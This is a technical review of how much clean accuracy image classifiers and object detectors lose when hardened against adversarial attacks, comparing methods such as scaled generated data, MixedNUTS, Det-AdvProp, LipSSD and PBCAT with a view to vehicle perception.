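The most robust ImageNet classifier labels 78.8% of clean images correctly. That is 12.2 points below the best standard model, which reaches 91.0%, but only 3.8 points below the median standard model. The 12.2-point gap matters to a developer who could otherwise use the best classifier available, but it includes differences in architecture and pretraining that have nothing to do with robustness. Comparing robust and standard models with the same architecture gives a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to hardening itself. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its own year barely changes the results, because standard models set the current accuracy records by 2020 on CIFAR and in 2022 on ImageNet.

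The matched comparison is also imperfect, because no one had published a standard accuracy for the exact architecture of 94 of the 184 matched models. For these, *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy of a related architecture. This seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100, where the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a stated gap of 20.2 points. Those figures imply a baseline of 95.34%, which is a related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricting the comparison to the ten exact matches on CIFAR-100 lowers the mean gap from 17.5 points to 14.0. On the other three tracks, the same restriction changes the gap by about half a point at most.

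Other choices probably make the gaps look too small. The standard ImageNet networks were trained with their original recipes, although better ones now exist. About a quarter of the hardened models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used additional training data, while most of their standard counterparts did not.

*VanillaBench* counts two models that beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points, and its text mentions a third that does so by 0.17 points. Two of the three are only approximately matched to their baselines, so they are poor evidence that robustness can come without a loss of accuracy. Some captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, no hardened CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. The tables are more reliable because they agree with one another.

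Training the same network both normally and adversarially avoids these problems. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, did this with two common networks at a perturbation limit of 8/255. With adversarial training, the smaller ResNet-18 lost 11.0 percentage points of nominal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100, and the larger WideResNet-28-10 lost 9.0 and 18.1. Plain adversarial training without extra data therefore reduces accuracy more than the matched averages for CIFAR-10 suggest.

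### A smaller or varied perturbation limit

A training method can usually produce a range of models, from accurate but fragile to robust but less accurate. These models form a curve when plotted by clean and robust accuracy. Some remedies only move a model along this curve, while others shift the curve so that one score improves without the other falling.

Lowering ε during training chooses a point. Hou and Liu trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five limits, the first being standard training, and tested every network with twenty-step PGD at each limit:

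| ε in training | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy under an attack of that size by 29 points. Moving from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points but improves accuracy under a 4/255 attack by only 0.2 points, so an engineer who considers 4/255 the largest realistic change would gain almost nothing from it. The loss from a small ε also depends on the dataset. Training ResNet-18 at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200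 classes, and by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100.

Varying ε at random during training gives a similar result. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 this way, and it reached 87.6% accuracy on clean images and 39.2% under attack at ε = 8/255, which puts it between the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255.

Hou and Liu's own method gives the network ε as a second input. A small added module, which increases the number of parameters by 4.6%, converts ε into factors that rescale and shift the network's internal features, so one network can behave like several specialised ones. When ε matches the actual attack strength, the network correctly classifies 93.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.2% of images attacked at 8/255.

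But a vehicle has no information about whether an attack is under way or how strong it is. If the network's ε input is zero and the attacker uses 8/255, its accuracy falls to 11.7%. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown ε to future work. A vehicle that must always be prepared for 8/255 would need the input fixed at that value, which gives 87.4% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% under attack. The ordinary hardened network scores 84.1% and 43.1%, so the method improves both on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet-18 version has no clear advantage. Even with the correct ε as input, it scored about the same as a network trained at 4/255, both on clean images and under an 8/255 attack.

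ε can also vary from image to image. The *Robust Alignment* method of Wang and colleagues weakens the training perturbation for images close to the decision boundary and adds a term that encourages the network's outputs to change smoothly between altered images. Built into a strong existing method, it reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The most robust of the eleven methods in the comparison had 82.3% and 50.8%. This moves the curve, but by less than a point on either score, and another of the eleven methods had a higher clean accuracy of 84.1%.

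### More real or generated data

If limited data causes part of the loss, more data should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Earlier researchers added unlabelled photographs to the training set. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on sparse fine-tuning, credit this with improving the trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy. Later work mostly used generated images. A generator trained on a dataset can produce any number of new images in the same style, which can be used in adversarial training just like real ones.

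Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, three of which supplied at most 30 million. For images of a given quality, the results roughly followed a scaling law:

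$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is a test loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E stays the same however large both become. Higher-quality generated images lower E and make each additional image more useful.

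The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, after training on a mix of real images and 300 million distinct generated ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and about 44%, so data and scale together improved both scores substantially. A standard network of a similar type reaches about 95.3% clean accuracy, less than two points above the best robust network, although it was not trained on generated images.

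Part of this gain came from better use of computation. The previous best network had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their scaling law predicts that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same robust accuracy. The smaller size matters in a vehicle because the network is trained once but must process every frame.

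The highest RobustBench scores in *VanillaBench* also date from 2024. They come from MeanSparse, a modification that researchers apply to a network after training:

| Track | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The 2026 papers by Hou and Liu and by the two Wang groups report much lower robust accuracy, but they use smaller networks or far less training data.

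### The predicted ceiling and human performance

In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This is an extreme extrapolation, since all their experiments together used a little over 10²² operations.

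To find out why the law levels off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three of the researchers labelled the altered images and got about 64% right on average, but did much better on the unaltered versions. If people would label the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

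Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people to 96.5%. A limit of 8/255 is therefore too large for some tiny images.

The close match between the ceiling and the human score may be a coincidence, because it rests on three labellers and a long extrapolation. The images were also designed to fool the network, not people, so 90.5% is not a human robust accuracy in the usual sense, and people might score lower on images designed to fool them.

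### Larger and pretrained networks

Larger networks mainly improve robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested some of RobustBench's ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. Among three hardened networks of one design, the smallest (26 million parameters) had 74.5% clean and 43.1% robust accuracy, while the largest (104 million) had 75.8% and 49.6%. The largest network's robust accuracy was therefore 6.5 points higher, but its clean accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, or 13 images.

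The training method can matter more than size. The newer of two hardened versions of Swin-B, an image network with 88 million parameters, scored 3.8 points higher in clean accuracy and 14.3 points higher in robust accuracy.

Starting from a pretrained network does not prevent the loss of clean accuracy. In their sparse fine-tuning study, Wang and colleagues used ViT-B, a network with 85 million parameters pretrained on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.3% with standard training and 85.0% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 86.1% and 64.1%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 41.2%, about 30 points lower than Bartoldson and colleagues' network of nearly the same size. The two networks differ in design, but Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger training set of generated images probably explains most of the difference.

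Wang and colleagues' own method updates only 5% of the parameters that it considers for retraining. On ViT-B, it raised robust accuracy to 41.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.6%, so it mainly traded clean accuracy for robustness. MART, a training loss that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong, made a larger trade when all parameters were updated, reaching 44.7% robust accuracy and 75.9% clean accuracy.

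Pretraining on very large collections of web images can improve nominal performance, but the number of images poorly predicts the size of the improvement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares networks on ImageNet-C, a test set of artificially corrupted photographs. For one type of network, increasing the collection from 400 million to 2 billion images reduced the average error only from 38.4% to 37.5%, while a differently selected collection gave an error of 35.6%. These errors were measured under noise, blur and weather effects, so they do not show how the networks would perform against an attacker.

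### Mixing a standard and a hardened classifier

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities that a standard and a hardened classifier give to each class i:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(i) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{std}}(i) + \alpha\, p_{\text{rob}}(i), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1$$

Combining a standard classifier with a hardened one can work because hardened classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On a clean image, the standard classifier can correct a low-confidence mistake by the hardened one. Under attack, the hardened classifier has to be confident enough to outweigh the standard one.

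Standard classifiers lack this property, since an attack can make them extremely confident in a wrong answer. MixedNUTS therefore ignores their confidence and treats each of their answers as completely certain. The hardened classifier's answer is then used only if its probability for that class exceeds its probability for the standard classifier's class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, when α = 2/3. Suppose the standard classifier's answer is "ship". The result is "dog" if the hardened classifier gives 85% to "dog" and 10% to "ship", but "ship" if it gives them 55% and 30%.

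A formula with three adjustable parameters then widens the gap between the hardened classifier's high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Bai and colleagues choose these parameters and α so that the mixture keeps about 98.5% of the hardened classifier's correct answers under attack on the CIFAR datasets, and 99% on ImageNet. Neither network needs retraining, and changing the target percentage later changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

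On CIFAR-100, the mixture raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points over the hardened classifier, from 75.2% to 83.1%, and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced errors on clean images by 12% and increased errors under attack by 2.6%. The mixture gains far more clean accuracy for a given loss of robust accuracy than changing ε does. Combining networks is not enough to make a classifier robust, since an ordinary ensemble of five networks in Hou and Liu's experiments had 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 20.1% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

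The mixture needs at least 25% more computation per image than the hardened classifier alone. It is also harder to test, because treating the standard classifier's answer as certain removes the gradient that PGD follows. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around this, and their reported robust accuracies come from the adapted attack.

### From small images to road scenes

None of these results comes from road images. A full camera frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, and the computation in a typical image network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The best CIFAR-10 result also used 6,000 generated images for every original training image. Doing the same with full street scenes would take an enormous amount of computation, and the generator would have to produce realistic images of situations that are rare in its training data.

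A high score under AutoAttack does not imply protection against a sticker or a patterned jacket. Clean accuracy is an incomplete measure of nominal performance. Wang and colleagues' hardened ViT-B remained less accurate than the standard version on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images (69.6% versus 77.0%), so hardening did not make up for the clean accuracy it lost by improving accuracy in bad conditions.

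The largest difference between CIFAR or ImageNet and vehicle perception is the task. Every test image in these datasets shows an object from a known list, and the classifier only has to name it. It cannot miss the object or report one on an empty road, the errors that matter most when a vehicle has to decide whether to brake.

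## How much accuracy object detectors lose, and what reduces the loss

The first hardened detectors lost far more accuracy than hardened classifiers usually do. One example is SSD, a detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass. Adversarial training with Zhang and Wang's 2019 method lowered its clean mAP from 77.5 to 48.0 on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022, *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*). Some later detectors have lost only a point or two, but they often protect only against much weaker attacks. Unless noted otherwise, the mAP figures below use AP50's 50% overlap rule to decide whether a box is correct.

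### Why detectors are harder to harden

Unlike a classifier, a detector predicts whether each candidate region contains an object (its "objectness"), where the object's bounding box lies, and what class the object belongs to. It then discards low-confidence boxes and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps only the most confident one. An attacker can interfere with any of these steps, and can target any pedestrian in an image that contains several.

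The training loss of YOLOv4, a fast detector that also works in a single pass, adds up three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

Detectors' training losses penalise errors in objectness, location and class. The pixel changes that most disturb a label often differ from those that most shift a box. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* that the class and location gradients differ in size and direction, so they can partly cancel when an attack targets the summed loss, producing weak training examples. Zhang and Wang's method avoids this by making two altered copies of each training image, one to attack the labels and one to attack the locations. The detector trains on the copy with the higher total loss.

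Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, measured how an attack's effect depends on which part of the detector's loss it targets. On KITTI, a set of street images with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, their standard YOLOv4 had a clean mAP of 80.1. A ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 lowered mAP by 9.6 points when it targeted the classification loss, 10.7 when it targeted the localization loss, and 55.8 when it targeted the objectness loss. Testing only the first two attacks would have made an unprotected detector look fairly robust. SSD has no separate objectness score and treats "background" as one more class, which probably explains why attacking its classification loss alone reduces its mAP to 1.8 on Pascal VOC.

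Choi and Tian then trained versions of YOLOv4 against single-step attacks on different losses and tested each one with a PGD attack on the objectness loss. The perturbation limit was 4/255 throughout. The second dataset is a selection of traffic-related classes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Loss attacked during training | KITTI, mAP under attack | COCO traffic classes, mAP under attack |
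|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Location | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Class | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Stronger of class and location (Zhang and Wang) | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Strongest of all three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone worked better than training on the strongest of three attacks each time, even when the test attacked the total loss (48.8 against 41.9 mAP). Choi and Tian suspect that the gradients for class and location conflict more on KITTI, so that protecting one weakens the other. On COCO images, the two methods performed about equally. Choi and Tian don't report mAP on unattacked images for the adversarially trained detectors, so it is unknown how much accuracy this training loses there.

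Clean and altered images can also conflict with each other during training. Dong and colleagues took a hardened SSD, trained it for a few more steps on one batch of images and measured how the loss changed on another. Training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images but raised it on most altered ones. Training on altered images raised the loss on most clean ones, and by a larger amount. They also compared the gradients that the two kinds of image produce for the network's parameters:

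$$R = \frac{g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|^2}$$

For a small training step on altered images, R is roughly how much the loss on clean images falls for each unit that the loss on altered images falls. If R is −0.2, lowering the loss on altered images by 1 raises the loss on clean images by 0.2. In the first few layers of the hardened SSD, R was sometimes negative. Only these negative values are clear evidence of a conflict, because a positive R means that the step helps both kinds of image, although Dong and colleagues also regard high positive values as harmful interference.

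### Why the reported losses differ so widely

Several groups have published results for Zhang and Wang's method, and the losses range from 1.5 to 32 points of clean mAP. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Huang and Pan, 2020) and *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) both report such results.

| Results from | Detector and dataset | Limit in training | Clean mAP, standard | Clean mAP, hardened | Share lost |
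|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | EfficientDet-D3, COCO | 1/255 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | EfficientDet-D1, COCO | 1/255 | 40.2 | 38.0 | 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | YOLO-V3, COCO | about 2.6/255 | 54.5 | 48.8 | 10% |
| Dong and colleagues | SSD, COCO | 8/255 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 42% |
| Dong and colleagues | SSD, Pascal VOC | 8/255 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 38% |
| Lébé and colleagues | SSD with batch normalisation, Pascal VOC | ℓ2 limit of 1 | 78.7 | 46.6 | 41% |
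| Lébé and colleagues | SSD without batch normalisation, Pascal VOC | ℓ2 limit of 1 | 78.7 | 64.1 | 19% |

The EfficientDet scores are averages over several overlap thresholds, so they are lower than scores at 50% overlap. Chen and colleagues put the loss in the original 2019 paper at 12 points, while Xu and colleagues put it at about 25 points on Pascal VOC.

Among the rows with an ℓ∞ limit, the share of accuracy lost rises steeply with the limit. A loss of 1.5 points at 1/255 is consistent with a loss of nearly 30 at 8/255, because the detectors learned to resist very different attacks. The dataset also affects how many points a detector loses. SSD lost 17.8 points on COCO and 29.5 on Pascal VOC, but it started from a much lower score on COCO, so the share it lost there was slightly larger.

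The loss also depends on the detector and the details of training. Xu and colleagues gave clean and altered images equal weight and compared training attacks of one, two and three steps on Pascal VOC. With ordinary adversarial training, the clean score of YOLO-V3 fell from 72.4 with one step to 60.4 with three. The clean score of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them, fell only from 83.4 to 82.2, partly because the detector had gained little robustness. Its average score under several PGD attacks was 7.4 after one-step training and 13.7 after three-step training, while YOLO-V3 scored 20.1 in both cases.

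Xu and colleagues suspect that the large early accuracy losses came partly from training with a single large attack step, which had also failed when Mądry and colleagues used it to train classifiers.

Batch normalisation may be another avoidable cause of the loss, as the last two rows of the table suggest. It rescales a network's internal features using their mean and spread over a batch of training images. Without it, the SSD of Lébé and colleagues scored 17.5 points higher on clean images, and its mAP under an attack on the labels rose from 7.5 to 16.8. The two versions may also have used different optimisers, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference. Still, more than half of the original loss on clean images was unnecessary for this level of robustness.

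### Separate processing for clean and altered images

Batch normalisation can cause trouble because clean and altered images produce features with different means and spreads, and shared statistics fit neither well. Det-AdvProp, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps two sets of statistics. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Make one altered copy that attacks the labels and one that attacks the locations, each with a single step.
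2. Keep the copy with the higher total loss, as in Zhang and Wang's method.
3. Pass the clean image through the network with the clean statistics, and the altered copy with the other set.
4. Adjust the shared parameters to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The second set of statistics is not needed after training, so the finished detector is as fast as a standard one. With a limit of 1/255, Det-AdvProp raised the clean mAP of EfficientDet-D3 from 46.8 to 47.6, whereas Zhang and Wang's method lowered it by 1.5 points at the same limit. The gains across six sizes of EfficientDet were between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as much computation as standard training, but standard training for three times as long raised the D3 score only to 47.0.

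Det-AdvProp is meant to improve nominal performance, not to protect against attackers. On COCO-C, the COCO counterpart of ImageNet-C, it raised the mAP of EfficientDet-D4 from 30.1 to 32.8. Zhang and Wang's method also raised D3's mAP on COCO-C, from 28.8 to 29.9, despite a lower clean score. But Chen and colleagues report no mAP under attack. The finished detector uses the clean statistics for every image, including those an attacker has altered, so its corruption results are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

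RobustDet, the detector of Dong and colleagues, applies the separation by passing clean and altered images through different filters. A small additional network computes a set of weights from each image, and these weights determine how each adapted layer blends several alternative filters into one. The detector is trained to make the weights for clean images differ from those for altered images.

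On Pascal VOC, RobustDet had a clean mAP of 75.4, 2.1 points below the standard SSD. Under attacks of up to 8/255, it scored 41.5 against attacks on labels and 45.2 against attacks on locations, compared with 29.1 and 31.9 for Zhang and Wang's method. A version that also learned to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one scored 45.9 and 49.1 under the same attacks and 74.8 on clean images. On COCO, a harder dataset, the basic version lost 5.3 points of clean mAP.

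RobustDet's protection depends on the small network recognising an attack. Hou and Liu's classifier had a similar problem because it needed the attack strength as an input. RobustDet instead estimates what it needs from the image, but an attacker can try to make that estimate wrong too. Dong and colleagues trained the small network to keep a margin between clean and altered images, and without that margin the score under a label attack fell from 41.5 to 37.3. However, their comparison included only attacks designed to make the detector fail. An attack designed specifically to make an altered image pass as clean would be a stricter test.

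### Hardened backbones and matched features

A detector's backbone, which usually holds most of its parameters, turns an image into features that later layers use to predict boxes and labels. Developers normally take the backbone from a classifier trained on ImageNet, then fine-tune the whole detector.

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removes the benefit of starting with a more robust classifier. One of their classifiers, pretrained with adversarial examples, was 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet than the standard version and made fewer errors on corrupted images. But after fine-tuning on COCO, detectors built on such classifiers were no better than those built on standard ones, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted images.

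A hardened backbone seems more useful if the fine-tuning is adversarial too. Li and colleagues even consider such a backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of detectors. They compared two hardened versions of Faster R-CNN. One used Zhang and Wang's method with an ordinary backbone. The other used AdvOD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that starts from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. On Inria, a set of photographs of people, the standard detector had a clean AP50 of 96.2, the version with the ordinary backbone 92.3, and AdvOD 95.9. Against the clothing pattern AdvTexture, the version with the ordinary backbone scored 1.4 and AdvOD 30.5. AdvOD's training recipe also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backbone.

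The approach also limits the choice of detector. Li and colleagues left out recent YOLO models because no adversarially trained versions of their custom backbones were available. A developer who wants to use one of these models would first have to adversarially train its backbone on ImageNet.

During adversarial training, Xu and colleagues instead penalise the detector when its backbone's features for an altered image differ from its own features for the clean original or from a standard detector's features for that original. Matching the standard detector's features passes on what that detector has learned about clean images. For YOLO-V3 with three-step training on Pascal VOC, the penalties raised the clean score from 60.4 to 67.7 and the average score under attack from 20.1 to 24.1. With one-step training on COCO, they raised the clean score from 49.0 to 51.0, still 3.5 points below standard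 training, and the attacked score from 8.9 to 12.0. Matching features therefore recovers part of the lost clean accuracy and improves robustness, but scores under attack remain low.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

Instead of relying on adversarial training, Lébé and colleagues restrict how fast the network's output can change, as Prach and Lampert did with classifiers. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every image x and every change δ,

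$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1. For a convolutional layer, the constant is the largest singular value, which is the most its weights can stretch an input. Capping that value at 1 would be enough to keep the network's constant within this limit, but singular values below 1 would weaken the training signal. A signal that shrinks to 80% at each of 20 layers ends up at about 1% of its original size.

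LipSSD therefore keeps all the factors close to 1. At each training step it repeatedly applies a correction to the layer's weights, which changes each factor s as follows:

$$s \;\leftarrow\; \tfrac{3}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^3$$

A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. A variant called SLipSSD rescales the layers' outputs, which allows a larger constant and makes the detector more accurate but less robust. Developers can also adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness with a single setting in the classification loss, which controls how far apart the scores of different classes must be during training.

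Lébé and colleagues tested the method on two single-pass detectors, SSD and FCOS. They used KITTI and LARD, a set of simulated aircraft approaches in which the detector has to find the runway. The attacks can change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column shows attacks designed to make the detector miss objects.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean mAP | Attack on class | Attack on location | Vanishing attack |
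|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| KITTI | FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 | 36.9 | 57.5 |
| KITTI | LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |
| LARD | FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
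| LARD | LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 82.4 |

On KITTI, SLipSSD became much more robust with no loss of clean mAP. On LARD, both SSD variants kept their clean scores but remained weak under attack. LipFCOS became far more robust, but its clean score fell by 7.7 points.

These results concern attacks that make faint or very local changes to an image. The detectors process images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million colour values. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 change of 1 evenly across the image can shift each value by only 0.14 brightness levels out of 255. Under the same limit, an attacker who alters only a distant pedestrian, 20 pixels wide and 20 high, can shift each value by about 7 levels. With a limit three times as large, the location attack reduced LipSSD's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 48.9, and the standard SSD's to 7.0.

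On Pascal VOC, accuracy on clean images fell sharply, from 78.7 for the standard SSD to 65.1 for SLipSSD and 56.6 for LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on such a dataset, which has 20 classes while KITTI has three and LARD has one. Classifiers likewise lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The restricted layers also cannot start from ordinary pretrained weights.

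Adversarial training worked better than SLipSSD on Pascal VOC. The adversarially trained SSD without batch normalisation had nearly the same clean mAP as SLipSSD (64.1 versus 65.1), but scored 16.8 versus 2.7 under a label attack with an ℓ2 limit of 5. Combining the two approaches lowered clean mAP to 61.2. The combination did slightly worse against the attacks used in training but better against all four other attacks, including by 15 points against one that changes object labels.

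Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training a standard SSD, but once trained, it needs no more computation than one. It offers no mathematical guarantee of correct detections, partly because the layer that predicts box positions is unrestricted. Median smoothing guarantees limits on how far an attack can change a detector's output, but Lébé and colleagues note that it needed 2,000 passes through the network for one detection, which would be far too slow for a moving vehicle.

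### Pixel noise and physical patches

The remedies above mostly address small changes to pixel values, and a printed patch changes the image far more. If a patch of 100 by 100 pixels shifts every colour value by half its range, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 87, while the largest limit Lébé and colleagues tested was 5. Even a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could change its output a great deal in response to such a patch.

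Li and colleagues tested how well training detectors to resist noise also protects them against physical attacks. They compared three training methods on three detectors. The methods were standard training; AdvOD, which uses faint noise over the whole image; and their own PBCAT, which adds patches. The AdvPatch attack uses a printed patch. The AdvCaT attack uses a clothing pattern, as AdvTexture does, but its pattern looks like ordinary camouflage. The scores are AP50 for detecting people under attack.

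| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Noise (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Patches and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Noise (AdvOD) | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | Patches and noise (PBCAT) | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
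| DN-DETR | Noise (AdvOD) | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | Patches and noise (PBCAT) | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Noise training helped Faster R-CNN against all three attacks. It made FCOS 24 points worse against the printed patch, although it raised FCOS's score from 17.6 to 26.7 against a different patch attack on COCO. DN-DETR gained resistance to the printed patch but not to the clothing. A developer who accepts a lower clean mAP for protection against pixel noise may therefore get a detector that is no safer, or even less safe, against the attack it actually faces.

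Defences that target patches can be just as narrow in the attacks they stop. Some leave the detector unchanged and try to find and remove patches from the image first. Jedi, the best of these in Li and colleagues' comparison, raised Faster R-CNN's score against AdvPatch from 37.3 to 64.4, but the detector with Jedi scored only 2.3 against AdvTexture. Jedi also lowered the detector's clean score from 96.2 to 92.3.

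All the detectors in this section work on camera images, so the losses and gains above cannot be assumed to hold for LiDAR. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses, and an attacker would add, remove or move points instead of changing brightness. An attack limit expressed in brightness levels therefore has no direct equivalent for LiDAR.

### Training on patches and faint noise

PBCAT gets its better results by combining patches on objects with faint noise across each training image. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, which PBCAT places at a random position near the centre of the object's box. A fixed position would let the detector use the patch to locate the box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half to which the detector's loss is most sensitive. It can change pixel values inside these squares by up to 64/255, while the noise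 across the whole image is limited to 4/255.

Training a Faster R-CNN only on square patches did not work. It scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than the standard detector, and 1.6 against AdvTexture. Adding the noise raised these scores to 72.8 and 24.9, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised them further to 77.6 and about 60. Larger training patches did not help much against clothing. Li and colleagues suggest that a large patch hides too much of the object for the detector to learn from the image, whereas faint noise covers everything but leaves the object visible.

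The loss of clean accuracy appears small. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on the Inria photographs from 96.2 to 95.4. On the images with a rendered figure, it raised the clean score from 86.4 to 92.5, and noise training alone had the same effect. That test uses only 130 backgrounds and artificial figures, so the gain may not apply to real streets. Both tests involve a single class. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of clean accuracy. They trained the detector on all 80 COCO classes but do not report its clean score on COCO. On COCO images with a patch on every object, PBCAT reached an average AP50 of 37.8 across all classes, compared with 30.7 for noise training and 18.4 for standard training.

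The hardened detector is more difficult to fool when the attacker does not have it. Li and colleagues used two methods to design patches on a standard Faster R-CNN, then tested both detectors on them. The hardened detector scored 90.9 and 86.3, compared with 31.7 and 54.4 for the standard one. In videos of people in adversarial clothing, the hardened detector found the person in most frames. Training the hardened detector took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, ten hours longer than noise training.

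### Choosing a model by its maximum clean loss

Xu and colleagues rank detectors by the average of their clean and attacked scores. By that rule, LipSSD would beat the standard SSD on Pascal VOC under a vanishing attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3. LipSSD scores 56.6 on clean images and 37.4 on attacked ones, an average of 47.0, while the standard SSD scores 78.7 and 2.2, an average of 40.5. But choosing LipSSD would lower the clean score by 22 points. Weighting the two scores equally makes sense only if clean and attacked images matter equally, which is unlikely on public roads.

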